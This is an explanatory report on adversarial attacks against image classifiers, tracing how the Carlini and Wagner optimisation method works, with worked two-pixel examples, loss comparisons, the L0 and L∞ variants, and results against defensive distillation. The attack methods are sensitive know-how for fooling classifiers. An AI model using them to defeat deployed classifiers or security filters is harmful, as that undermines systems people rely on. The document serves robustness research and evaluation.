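# Universal adversarial attack frameworks built on the Carlini and Wagner method

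## What is an adversarial attack, and what would make an attack framework universal?

An adversarial attack takes an input that a trained machine-learning model handles correctly and changes it slightly to make the model get it wrong. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) called the altered inputs "adversarial examples". They used changes that a person can hardly see to make AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, label pictures of quite different things as ostriches.

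In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) wrote the search for adversarial inputs as an optimisation problem with separate parts. One part measures the size of the change, another measures how far the model is from making the desired error, and a constraint keeps the altered image valid. Researchers have since created new attacks by replacing these parts one at a time, and some have described the result as a universal framework.

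### The classifier and the attacker

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one score for each class. For a greyscale image, the input x is a list of pixel brightnesses, each between 0 and 1. The raw scores are called logits, written Z. A final step called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, two classes with logits 2 and 1 have probabilities of about 73% and 27%. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the classifier's answer is always the class with the highest logit.

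The attacker adds a perturbation δ to x. If x + δ is still a valid image and the network now misclassifies it, x + δ is an adversarial example. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class, such as the ostrich, while an untargeted attack may produce any wrong class. Carlini and Wagner note that a targeted attack can always be made untargeted by running it against every wrong class and keeping the successful example closest to x. This method is accurate but slow when there are a thousand classes.

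Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how each logit responds to a small change in each pixel. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs. Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access and defend this as realistic because an attacker without it can train a substitute network on the target's outputs, and adversarial examples that fool the substitute often fool the target too.

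### Four ways to measure a change

To call a change slight, one needs a measure of its size. Four are in common use, all known as norms:

- L0 is the number of entries that change.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest single change.

A small L∞ norm allows slight changes to every pixel, while a small L0 norm allows drastic changes to a few pixels. When computing L0 for a colour image, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its three colour values change, whereas some earlier work counted each value separately. They also concede that no norm perfectly measures what people see as similar.

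A small example shows how much the smallest perturbation depends on the norm. The input is x = (0.3, 0.5), and the classifier has two classes, A and B. The logit of B minus the logit of A is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.9, which equals −1 at x, so the classifier chooses A. Counting a tie as success, a perturbation δ succeeds when 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ is at least 1. The table gives a smallest perturbation for each norm, along with its size in the other three.

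| Norm to minimise | Best δ | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (0.12, 0.16) | 2 | 0.28 | **0.2** | 0.16 |
| L∞ | (1/7, 1/7) | 2 | 0.286 | 0.202 | **0.143** |
| L1 | (0, 0.25) | 1 | **0.25** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| L0 | (0, 0.25) | **1** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The L2 solution moves the input toward the boundary between the classes at a right angle. L∞ counts only the largest change, so the second value can change as much as the first without increasing the norm. L1 counts a unit of change the same in either value, so the smallest perturbation changes only the value with the larger weight, 4. L0 counts only how many values change, so there is more than one solution. For example, δ = (1/3, 0) also succeeds by changing a single value.

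The first two rows follow a general formula. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows that the smallest L2 perturbation of a linear classifier is the gap to the boundary divided by the Euclidean length of the weights, here 1/√(3² + 4²) = 1/5. For L∞, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 4. By the same reasoning, the divisor for L1 is the largest absolute weight, 4.

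The L∞ case also helps explain why changes too faint to notice can work on real images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observe in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if a linear classifier has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in the right direction moves the output by εmn. The effect is small with two inputs, but images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. With an average weight magnitude of 1, a shift of just 0.01 per pixel moves the output by 7.84.

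### What an attack proves, and what it leaves open

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, because a closer error may exist. Suppose that an attack on the two-value classifier returns δ = (0.2, 0.2). It works, since 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and its L2 length is about 0.283. The nearest error is therefore at most about 0.283 away, and in this case it is 0.2 away.

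Proving a lower bound requires an argument that covers every possible perturbation. Here, 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ is at most five times the L2 length of δ, so it cannot reach 1 if δ is shorter than 0.2. The lower and upper bounds are therefore equal, and the minimum length is exactly 0.2. A failed attack gives no bound, because the network may be robust or the search may have been poor. Defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped earlier attacks, looked strong until Carlini and Wagner used a better search method.

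For real networks, the lower bound is the harder one to compute. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that exact verification is NP-hard, so the running time of every known method can become impractically long as the network grows. Verification tools either compute approximate bounds or take the time needed for a complete answer. In the L0 case, according to *FocusBranch* (2026), a complete answer guarantees that no change to up to ε pixels, whatever the new values, can alter the prediction.

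On a small enough network, one can compute both bounds and measure the gap between them. Carlini, Katz and colleagues did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), using an MNIST classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They tried to turn each of ten images into the nine other digits, first with the Carlini and Wagner attack and then with a verifier that repeatedly halved the interval in which the true minimum could lie. Under L∞ the verifier finished 38 of the 90 searches. In those, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the proved minimum 0.038, an average gap of about 12%. In many individual cases the gap was 30% or 40%, because the attack had settled into a local minimum, a point from which every small step looks worse though a better solution exists elsewhere. The attack's mean distance over all 90 searches was 0.063, so the verifier had mostly finished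 the cases where an adversarial example lay close to the original image, and the average gap over all 90 would probably be somewhat larger.

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, but the gap hasn't closed. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report a test on six image classifiers whose training was meant to make proofs easier. The competition's winning tool had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems and ran out of time on 2,994 of them. One of the networks classifies CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For an L∞ change of 2/255, the tool proved that 66.04% of the test images were safe and left 6.58% undecided, so the true share of safe images is between 66% and 73%. For a wider version of the same network, the undecided share rose to 14.33%.

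### Smallest change or fixed budget

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, as in the table above, while a fixed-budget attack looks for any perturbation within a preset size ε that causes one. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, the best perturbation against the two-value classifier is δ = (0.1, 0.1), which contributes 0.7 and fails. With a budget of 0.15, the best perturbation contributes 1.05 and succeeds. Each fixed-budget run shows only whether the attack succeeds at one ε, while the minimum-norm attack returns the threshold itself, 1/7.

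A practical argument for the fixed budget comes from *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013). An input that only just crosses the decision boundary is easy to thwart, because the defender can move the threshold slightly, so the paper has the attacker use the whole budget to make the error as confident as possible.

The two approaches meet when one measures a network over many images. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack with perturbations of size up to ε. Say a minimum-norm attack on five images finds errors at distances 0, 0.05, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.40, where the 0 belongs to an image that the network gets wrong unaltered. Robust accuracy at ε is then the fraction of these distances that exceed ε:

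ρ(ε) = (number of images with distance greater than ε) / 5

Robust accuracy is 80% with no perturbation, 60% at ε = 0.1, 40% at 0.15, 20% at 0.3, and zero from 0.4 onwards. Plotting these values against ε gives the robustness curve, which falls in steps. A minimum-norm attack produces the entire curve from one run per image, whereas a fixed-budget attack must be rerun for each point.

Because every distance is an upper bound, the measured curve lies on or above the true one. If a better attack finds an error for the fourth image at 0.14 instead of 0.20, robust accuracy at ε = 0.15 drops from 40% to 20%. The network is the same, and robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 does not change.

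A single point can also mislead because the curves of two networks can cross, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) stress in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Suppose a second network's five errors all lie at 0.11. At ε = 0.1 it scores 100%, well above the first network, but at 0.15 it scores zero. Which network is "more robust" therefore depends on the ε the evaluator picked.

### Attacks before 2017

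The early attacks defined the attacker's goal in different ways. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues used gradient descent within a fixed budget against support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and small neural networks that detect malicious PDF files. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear support vector machine, and an attacker who had only 100 sample files to train a substitute did nearly as well. The same year, Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimum-L2 problem for deep networks. They used an optimiser called L-BFGS to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss, searched for a suitable weight c, and found that many of the resulting images also fooled networks trained on different data. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues replaced this slow search with a single step that moves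 every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) aimed to alter as few input values as possible. Their attack, JSMA, ranks pixels by their influence on the target class and alters the most useful ones first. It reached the chosen class 97% of the time while changing 4.02% of the input values on average. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, takes the exact step for that linear version, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured its perturbations as about five times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method.

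### Two meanings of "universal"

In this literature, "universal" most often describes a perturbation. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) defines a universal perturbation as one fixed pattern that changes the model's prediction with high probability when added to almost any image. The attacker computes it once and reuses it, whereas each δ discussed so far is specific to one image.

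A universal framework is one algorithm that produces many kinds of attack when the user replaces a part of it. It may still compute a new perturbation for every image. This report is mainly about universality in this sense, and the attacks before 2017 show why people wanted it. L-BFGS worked with the L2 norm, the fast gradient sign method with L∞, and JSMA with L0, and the three procedures were unrelated. DeepFool came closest to a universal framework because it can be adapted to other norms by changing a formula, but it is untargeted and its formulas do not extend to L0.

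A simple test of universality is to run the framework on the two-value classifier. It should return (0.12, 0.16) when the user asks for the smallest L2 norm, (1/7, 1/7) for L∞, (0, 0.25) for L1 and a single changed value for L0, with the rest of the algorithm unchanged. It should also work with or without a chosen target class. Passing this test would show that the framework can handle different norms and targets, but only experiments on real networks can show whether it finds changes as small as those found by an attack built for one norm.

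## How does the Carlini and Wagner attack find a small change that works?

Carlini and Wagner start from the minimum-norm problem. Given an image x with n pixel values and a target class t, they look for the perturbation δ that solves:

minimise D(x, x + δ)

such that C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here D is a distance and C(x) is the class the network assigns to x. The last condition keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The condition on the class is the hard one because C is constant except at the boundaries between classes, where it jumps, so its slope doesn't indicate which way to search. The attack replaces this condition with a function whose slope can guide the search.

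### Turning the class condition into a penalty

The replacement is a function f that is at most zero exactly when the network chooses the target class. The one that worked best in Carlini and Wagner's tests was the margin loss, here in its simplest form:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , 0 )

The inner maximum is the highest logit among the other classes. As long as the target class trails, f equals the gap between that logit and the target's, and once the target catches up, f is zero. Carlini and Wagner then drop the class condition and add f to the quantity they minimise, with a positive weight c:

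minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ) such that x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Carlini and Wagner call the two problems equivalent in the sense that, for some value of c, they have the same best solution. In the L2 attack, D is the squared Euclidean length of δ. Squaring simplifies the derivative and does not change which perturbation is smallest.

The two-value classifier shows what c does. The target is class B, which trails by 1 at x = (0.3, 0.5), and a perturbation closes 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ of that gap. The quantity to minimise is therefore

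δ₁² + δ₂² + c · max(1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, 0)

While the attack is still failing, the gradient is (2δ₁ − 3c, 2δ₂ − 4c). Setting it to zero gives δ = (c/2)(3, 4). This perturbation points straight at the boundary and reduces the gap by (c/2)(9 + 16) = 12.5c.

At c = 0.04, δ is (0.06, 0.08), which closes only half the gap, so the attack fails. The total is 0.01 for the squared length plus 0.04 × 0.5 for the penalty, or 0.03. Reaching the boundary would raise the total to 0.04, so at this weight the minimum falls short of the boundary. At c = 0.08, δ is (0.12, 0.16), the smallest L2 perturbation that closes the whole gap.

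For c = 0.16 the formula would give a δ twice as long, but it holds only while f is positive. Beyond the boundary f is zero and the objective is just the squared length, so a shorter δ is always better. The minimum therefore stays on the boundary, at (0.12, 0.16), for every c from 0.08 upwards, and a weight that is too large does no harm if the problem is solved exactly.

### Keeping the pixel values valid

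The optimum for the two-value classifier is the input (0.42, 0.66), which is within the valid range. But many pixels in real images are pure black or white, and an unrestricted search would soon push them out of range. Carlini and Wagner tried three ways to prevent this.

Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step and then clips every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1. This can work badly with solvers that carry part of each step into the next, because the carried-over part does not reflect the clipping.

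Clipped gradient descent leaves the variables unclipped and computes f on a clipped copy. This creates flat spots in f. If a variable has drifted to 1.3, its clipped value is 1 and stays 1 when the variable moves to 1.2 or 1.4. The gradient of f with respect to that variable is therefore zero, even if a lower pixel value would help.

The third remedy is a change of variables. The search runs over a new variable w, which can take any value, and computes each pixel from it:

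xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so every pixel lies between 0 and 1 for any value of w, and the attack doesn't need a separate constraint to keep it in that range. For the two-value input, w starts at about (−0.42, 0) and ends at about (−0.16, 0.33).

The substitution makes pixels near the ends of the range respond less to changes in w. A pixel with value p moves by 2p(1 − p) per unit of w, which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.01. A pure black or white pixel would need an infinite w. The published code (Carlini, 2016, *l2_attack.py*) avoids this by shrinking the pixel values very slightly before converting them.

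### Comparing seven losses

Many functions at least roughly meet the condition on f, and Carlini and Wagner tested seven of them with each of the three remedies. For each of 1,000 random instances, they tried 20 values of c, chosen by binary search, and ran 10,000 steps of Adam for each value. Adam is a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable separately. The total was 200,000 steps per instance, each with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

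Two of the seven formulas need correcting before use. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (Carlini, 2022), Carlini admits to two errors in the list and calls them trivial, but doesn't say which formulas they affect. They are probably f₁ and f₅. The original paper gives f₁ as minus the cross-entropy loss plus 1. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is −log Fₜ, where Fₜ is the softmax probability of the target class. Minimising its negative would make the target less likely, so the sign must be wrong. The paper gives f₅ as −log(2Fₜ − 2), but Fₜ is never more than 1, so 2Fₜ − 2 is never positive and has no real logarithm. The natural repair is −log(2Fₜ), which reaches zero when Fₜ reaches one half.

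These are Carlini and Wagner's results on MNIST for randomly chosen target classes, with the two formulas corrected. Each cell gives the mean L2 distance and, in brackets, the share of instances where the attack succeeded. In the formulas, (a)⁺ is the larger of a and 0, and softplus(a) is log(1 + eᵃ), a smoothed version of (a)⁺.

| Loss | Formula | Tanh | Clipped | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
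| f₁ | −log Fₜ, minus a constant | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| f₂ | (max Fᵢ − Fₜ)⁺ | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f₃ | softplus(max Fᵢ − Fₜ) − log 2 | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| f₄ | (0.5 − Fₜ)⁺ | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| f₅ | −log(2Fₜ) | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| f₆ | (max Zᵢ − Zₜ)⁺ | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
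| f₇ | softplus(max Zᵢ − Zₜ) − log 2 | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The means cover only successful attacks, which makes losses that often fail look better than they are. For example, f₂ with tanh has the lowest mean in the table, 3.22, but it succeeded on only 44% of instances, and those were probably the easier ones.

The margin loss, f₆, has the same formula as f₂ but compares logits instead of probabilities. The attack always succeeded with f₆, but with f₂ it failed on between a quarter and more than half of the instances, depending on the remedy. The losses f₃ and f₇ differ in the same way and show the same pattern.

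The choice among the three remedies matters much less with a good loss. With f₆, projection did slightly better than tanh, and clipping did about 20% worse. Carlini and Wagner still chose tanh because it works with any solver, including those that use momentum.

### Why logits work better than probabilities

Carlini and Wagner measured how the target class's logit changes along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial example. It rises almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, flat at first and steep near the decision boundary.

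Suppose there are only two classes and the target's logit is 14 lower than the other's. The target's probability is then about 0.0000008, and raising its logit slightly increases that probability at a rate of only about 0.0000008 per unit. When the two logits are equal, the rate is 0.25, some 300,000 times higher. The margin between the logits changes at a rate of 1 in both cases.

No single c works well for a loss whose slope changes that much. If D is the plain length of δ, a short step of length s adds s to the distance and lowers the penalty by at most c × s × (slope of f), so the step reduces the total only if c is larger than 1 divided by the slope. The slope is tiny near the original image, so c has to be enormous there, but the same c makes the penalty far outweigh the distance near the boundary, where the slope is large. When Carlini and Wagner let c range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the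 average c for f₄ was a million.

Carlini and Wagner give the same explanation for cross-entropy, which they call the worst performer of the seven. They report an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image, against ½ at the closest adversarial example. This part of the argument is much weaker. In their table, cross-entropy succeeded every time, with perturbations 20% to 27% larger than those of the margin loss, while f₂, f₃ and f₄ often failed altogether. The reported gradient doesn't fit the mathematics either, because taking the logarithm undoes the flattening. When the target's logit is 14 below the highest, −log Fₜ changes at a rate of almost exactly 1 as that logit rises, much like the margin. One would expect a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ from the probability Fₜ itself.

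An earlier draft of the paper explains this more convincingly. Gradient descent can keep lowering the cross-entropy by making the perturbation larger, so it finds adversarial examples that are very strong but very far from the original input. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, notes that the margin loss is zero once the target class scores highest, so the attack then only shrinks the distance. The review describes this choice of loss as the only difference between Carlini and Wagner's formulation and the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues.

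For the two-value classifier with cross-entropy as the loss, the exact solution is (0.12, 0.16) only if c is 0.16. At c = 1, the solution is about 0.48 long, more than twice the necessary 0.2, because extra confidence keeps lowering the loss. With the margin loss, c = 1 still gives a length of 0.2. So cross-entropy can also find the smallest perturbation, but it needs a much more accurate c.

Because the experiment searched over 20 values of c, cross-entropy should come close to the margin loss, and the results for f₅ and f₇ suggest that it can. The repaired f₅ is cross-entropy minus a constant, and f₇ is nearly the same function but counts only the strongest rival class instead of all of them. Both came within about 3% of the margin loss. If the repairs are right, f₁ and f₅ should have produced the same results, so for one of them Carlini and Wagner probably ran a different function from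 the one described. The table is good evidence for using logits over raw probabilities, but it gives little indication of how far cross-entropy falls behind in general. Cross-entropy does break down when a computer rounds the target's probability to zero, as happened with defensive distillation.

### Choosing the weight c

If the problem is solved exactly, every c of at least 0.08 works equally well. With gradient descent, the choice of c matters because it affects the size of each step, which is finite.

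Suppose c = 1 and each step moves δ by 0.1 times the gradient. Starting from δ = 0, the first step goes to (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5 and is well past the boundary. The penalty is now zero, so each further step shrinks δ by a fifth. The length falls to 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and 0.205, and the attack succeeds at each of these lengths. The next step reduces it to 0.164, which is too short to cross the boundary, and the penalty then pushes δ back across. The search never settles, but an attacker who keeps the shortest successful δ ends up with a length of 0.205, close to the optimum.

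That result depends on the classifier being linear, so that every step lies along the same line. In a real network the boundary curves. A long first step in the direction that lowers f fastest can carry the search to a distant part of the boundary. Shrinking δ from there leads to the nearest point on that part, which may be much farther from x than the closest point on the whole boundary. Carlini and Wagner describe such a search as overly greedy.

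Carlini and Wagner measured how c affects the attack on MNIST by running the margin loss with values of c from 0.01 to 100. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the adversarial examples were farther from the original images. Their rule is to use the smallest c that works, so that the search reduces distance and loss together instead of dealing with one first. The result was within 5% of that from the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

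The right c differs from image to image. For a linear classifier it is twice the gap divided by the squared length of the weights, here 2/25, so a network with larger logits needs a smaller c. The attack has to search for it each time. Carlini's code starts at c = 0.001 and multiplies by 10 until an attack succeeds. It then tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked. On the two-value classifier, with an exact solution at every step, the default of nine steps would go like this:

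| Step | c | Share of the gap closed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1% | fails |
| 2 | 0.01 | 12.5% | fails |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100% | succeeds |
| 4 | 0.055 | 69% | fails |
| 5 | 0.0775 | 97% | fails |
| 6 | 0.0888 | 100% | succeeds |
| 7 | 0.0831 | 100% | succeeds |
| 8 | 0.0803 | 100% | succeeds |
| 9 | 0.0789 | 99% | fails |

The code restarts Adam from scratch for each new value of c and returns the closest adversarial example found at any step of any run, even if later steps or runs fail.

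These nested searches make the attack slow. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attacks, suggests fixing c to save time. This removes the outer search, but the chosen c may be too small for the attack to succeed or so large that the perturbation is bigger than necessary. The inner search can also be shortened somewhat, since Carlini and Wagner found that Adam came within 95% of the optimum in its first 1,000 steps in 92% of cases.

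### Confidence, restarts and rounding

The margin loss as described so far stops falling at a tie, and an adversarial example on the boundary is fragile. The full version has a confidence parameter κ, which is zero or more:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The loss now keeps falling until the target leads by κ. With κ = 0.5, the two-value attack must close a gap of 1.5 instead of 1. The smallest perturbation grows from (0.12, 0.16) to (0.18, 0.24), which increases its length from 0.2 to 0.3. The probability of class B rises from 50% to about 62%, and the smallest c that works rises from 0.08 to 0.12. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they want the smallest perturbation and raise it when they want adversarial examples that also fool a different network.

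The code writes the same loss as max(0, other − target + κ), which adds the constant κ and leaves the gradient unchanged. It counts an attack as successful only if the target's logit exceeds every other logit by more than κ. For an untargeted attack, the code swaps the two logits in the loss, so that minimizing it pushes some other class's logit above the original class's.

Putting the tanh substitution and the full margin loss together gives the finished L2 attack. For a given c, it searches for the w that solves:

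minimise ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

Gradient descent can still end in a local minimum. To make this less likely, Carlini and Wagner also run it from several random points near the original image, drawn from a ball whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In the earlier draft, they report that this reduced the L2 distance by 12% on average. The published code instead starts every run at the original image, so with the default settings the attack is somewhat weaker than the one in the paper.

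The last step is to round the result, because an image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while the search treats it as continuous. Rounding can move an input that barely crossed the boundary back to the original side. For example, the optimum (0.42, 0.66) becomes (107.1, 168.3) on the 255 scale, which rounds to (107, 168). Converted back, that input gives class B a score 0.006 below class A's, so the attack fails. Raising the first value to 108 puts B ahead again, at a distance of 0.2012, compared with 0.2 before rounding.

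When rounding to whole pixel values makes an attack fail, Carlini and Wagner repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time, and they report that this search never failed. Most earlier work had ignored the problem. The fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.1 moves each pixel by about 25 levels, so rounding rarely matters, but Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were often small enough for it to matter. Their success rates count only images with whole pixel values.

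### The parts that can be replaced

The attack has four parts that a researcher can exchange.

| Part | In the L2 attack | What else could take its place |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | squared L2 length | another norm, or a measure that is not a norm |
| Loss | logit margin with κ | any function that is at most zero when the attack succeeds |
| Validity constraint | tanh substitution | projection, clipping, or rules for inputs other than images |
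| Solver | Adam, with a binary search over c | another optimiser, or a fixed c |

*Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (2018) adapts the attack to networks that have a target pattern for each class instead of a single logit. These networks choose the class whose pattern is closest to their output. The highest output doesn't identify the chosen class, so the usual margin doesn't apply. The new loss is the distance from the output to the pattern of the class the attack is aiming for, minus the distance to the nearest other pattern, with negative values set to zero. The tanh substitution and the weight c are unchanged.

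The solver is just as easy to change. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes another software library, keeps the L2 objective and the binary search over c but uses plain gradient descent, finding each step size by repeated halving and doubling. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent, with or without momentum, produced solutions as good as Adam's but took longer.

Carlini later concluded that the original combination was too complicated. He recalls that Adam, the 10,000 steps, the binary search and the tanh substitution each improved the results by about 5%, but together made the attack slow and hard to understand. He thinks plain projected gradient descent, which other researchers soon made the standard attack, was the better choice. In the comparison of the seven losses, projection did at least as well as the tanh substitution with the margin loss on random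 targets, which supports his view of the substitution. The choice of loss mattered more, because replacing logits with probabilities made the attack fail on many of the same images.

However, the parts are not fully independent. Projection suits some solvers better than others, and a new loss changes the range of useful values for c. The distance is the hardest part to replace. The squared L2 length is smooth and has a nonzero gradient at every changed pixel. L0 has no useful gradient, and L∞ has one only for the largest change, so Carlini and Wagner had to build a separate procedure for each of these two norms around the same loss.

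## How did the method become three attacks, and what did they show about defensive distillation?

Carlini and Wagner wanted to test defensive distillation, whose inventors had argued that it was secure under L0 and L∞, so an L2 attack alone would not have been enough.

### Changing as few pixels as possible

Shrinking a pixel's change from 0.2 to 0.1 leaves the L0 norm the same. The norm falls only when the change reaches exactly zero, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The squared L2 length favours many small changes over a few large ones, so Carlini and Wagner use the L2 attack only to find out which pixels matter least:

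1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that may still change. At first, that means all of them.
2. Multiply each pixel's change δᵢ by the gradient of f for that pixel at the adversarial example. The size of the product estimates how much the pixel helped to lower f.
3. Return the pixel with the smallest product to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last success.

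On the two-value classifier, the first run gives (0.12, 0.16). The gradient of f on the failing side of the boundary is (−3, −4), so multiplying each change by its gradient component gives products of size 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to the gap of 1. The procedure freezes the first value, and the second run gives (0, 0.25). Freezing the second value as well would leave nothing to change, so (0, 0.25) is the answer. Carlini and Wagner found that ranking pixels by the size of the change alone, though simpler, led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

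Taken literally, the published formula would freeze the most useful pixel, because it picks the smallest signed product, and the product is negative for a pixel whose change lowers f. Carlini (2016), in *l0_attack.py*, uses absolute values, which is clearly the intended rule. The code also saves time by freezing several pixels per round, up to about 0.3 times the square root of the number changed, or six when 400 pixels have changed.

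*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) describes the procedure as the opposite of JSMA, which starts with no changed pixels and adds the most influential ones. Both are greedy and can miss the smallest set of pixels. Suppose the attack must close a gap of 1 by brightening pixels. Two pixels have weight 3 and brightness 0.8, so each can close at most 0.6 of the gap. A third has weight 1.1 and is black, so it could close the gap alone. The L2 attack spreads its changes in proportion to the weights, so the third pixel closes only about 0.06 of the gap. The procedure therefore freezes that pixel first and changes the other two, when changing one would have been enough.

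For each run, the attack starts with a very small c and doubles it until the L2 attack succeeds. It also starts each search from the previous solution, which is usually close to the next one. These two steps make it about as fast as the L2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though it remains much slower on large images.

### Limiting the largest change

Carlini and Wagner first tried putting the L∞ norm straight into the objective:

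minimise c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞

The problem appears even with two values. Suppose c = 0.2 and each step moves δ by 0.1 times the gradient. From zero, the search goes to (0.06, 0.08), where only the second value is penalized because it is larger. The next step lowers that value and raises the first, giving (0.12, 0.06). The first value is now larger, so it is penalized instead. The search continues through (0.08, 0.14) and (0.14, 0.12) to (0.10, 0.20), where it first succeeds. The largest change is then 0.20, 40% above the optimum of 1/7. Smaller steps would help in this example, but an image has hundreds or thousands of values, and each step restrains only one of them while the loss keeps changing the rest.

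The repair is to penalise every change that exceeds a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The threshold τ starts at 1. If the attack succeeds with every change below τ, the procedure multiplies τ by 0.9 and restarts from that solution. Otherwise it stops. All the large changes shrink together, so the search no longer alternates between them. The paper prints the penalty without the absolute value, presumably by mistake, since that version would not penalize negative changes.

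With an exact solution at every step, the two-value attack succeeds at each τ down to 0.9¹⁸, or about 0.150. It fails at the next threshold, 0.135, which is below 1/7 (about 0.143). The largest change in the answer is therefore between 0.143 and 0.150. In general, lowering τ by 10% at a time can leave the result up to 11% above the minimum, even before any errors from gradient descent.

### Results against earlier attacks

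Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks with the same design as those in the original distillation experiments. They report results for three kinds of target: the easiest wrong class for each image (best case), a random one (average case) and the hardest (worst case). The CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate, and a best-case attack doesn't need to change an image the network already gets wrong, which lowers the best-case averages.

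The table gives mean distances over successful attacks, with success rates below 100% in brackets. JSMA-Z computes its gradients from the logits and JSMA-F from the probabilities. The iterative gradient sign method takes many small steps instead of one.

| Attack | MNIST best | MNIST average | MNIST worst | CIFAR best | CIFAR average | CIFAR worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L0:** new attack | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
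| JSMA-Z | 20 | 56 | 180 (98%) | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA-F | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |
| **L2:** new attack | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | 2.11 | – | – | 0.85 | – | – |
| **L∞:** new attack | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.22 | 0.26 (42%) | – (0%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

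The L0 attack made the largest improvement. For random targets, it changed about a third as many pixels as the better version of JSMA on MNIST, and less than a quarter as many on CIFAR-10. The improvement under L∞ was small, and on CIFAR-10 with the easiest target, the iterative gradient sign method found changes 15% smaller than the L∞ attack did. This contradicts the paper's claim that its attacks are "never worse". The paper also claims a 2 to 10 times improvement under L0 and L2, but the L2 improvement over DeepFool on MNIST was only 1.55 times.

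The L2 row lists an average of 1.76 for random MNIST targets, while the earlier comparison of seven losses listed 3.47 for the margin loss. The earlier table probably lists squared lengths, since the square root of 3.47 is 1.86. If so, the percentage differences between its losses would be about half as large in plain L2 terms.

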